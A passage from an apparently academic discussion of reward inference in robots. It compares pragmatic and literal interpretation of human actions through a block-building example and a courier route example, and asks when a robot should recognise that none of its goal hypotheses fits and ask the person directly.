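
Their remedy is a *pragmatic* robot, which treats her actions as attempts to teach it. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made this clear by placing a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the first shape. In this class of problems, a person who understands the convention can get the shape she wants whatever the robot believed at first.

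This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's result that it is safer to interpret people literally. Suppose three quarters of people want the other shape, the robot has this information, and nobody is trying to teach it. A literal robot always builds the other shape, so it is wrong 25 per cent of the time, while a pragmatic robot misreads half of the people who want that shape, so it is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, however accurate its model of them is, which gives people more control over the result. This is a good argument when people can learn how the robot interprets them. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can place her block on top next time, whereas people who want the first shape can do nothing to make the literal robot build it.

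But this reply doesn't help the courier who likes the river, because no action of hers can point to a reward that the robot hasn't considered. The robot could instead check whether any of its hypotheses explains her behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw actions that were very unlikely under every goal. Ten trips in a row on C should have that effect, since even a money-saver would take C only 10 per cent of the time. The robot could then ask her an open question, such as why she prefers C. However, the check fails when a wrong hypothesis fits her behaviour well. A time-saver who wrongly believes that roadworks are blocking A will take B every day, just as a reliable money-saver would, so the robot would have no reason to ask.
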